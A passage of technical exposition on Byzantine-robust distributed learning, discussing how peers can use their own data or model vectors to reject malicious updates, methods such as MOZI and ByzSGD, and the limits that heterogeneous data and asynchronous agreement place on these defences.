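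This protection works separately for each peer, and it can cause honest peers' models to diverge. Suppose peer A's data average 0, peer B's average 10, and both models are at 5, the best compromise. A malicious peer sends A an update towards 0 and B an update towards 10. Both peers accept because each update reduces the recipient's loss. A and B also reject each other's honest updates, which would increase the recipient's loss, so their models would diverge even without an attack.

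El-Mhamdi and colleagues make a similar objection to MOZI, an earlier peer-to-peer method that filters models partly by their performance. An attacker can craft a model that does well on one peer's incomplete data and badly elsewhere. They also consider the filter unusable when peers have different data, since each peer's loss is then a biased measure of the average loss.

They do use a peer's own vector to speed up their averaging algorithm. With 100 peers, 10 of them malicious, minimum-diameter averaging may have to compare nearly six trillion sets of vectors. A peer that trusts its own vector can instead discard the f vectors furthest from it and average the rest, which takes very little computation. But this version tolerates slightly fewer malicious peers, since it requires n ≥ 7f + 1 rather than n ≥ 6f + 1.

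Clients can also use their own data to check a server. In the synchronous version of ByzSGD, by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, each client downloads a model from just one server and compares it with the model its own gradient would have produced. The client rejects the server's model if the two are too far apart or if the client's gradient changes unusually sharply between rounds. Using one server per client reduces the number of messages, but the method still requires 3s + 2 servers, and the check relies on clients having similar data.

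Vaidya and Garg's proof shows that self-trust can conflict with agreement in an asynchronous network. For d + 2 participants, one of which may be a traitor, the proof uses inputs for which each participant that has replied can safely output only its own input. These inputs differ, so the participants cannot agree.

A signature avoids this problem because anyone can check it. The owner of a private dataset cannot prove to others that an update failed the test without revealing the data, and even then the others would have to trust that the data were genuine. Peers who need a shared model therefore still need an agreement procedure and enough honest participants to run it. A hospital that only wants a good model for its own patients does not need such a procedure, and can use its own records to decide which updates to accept.
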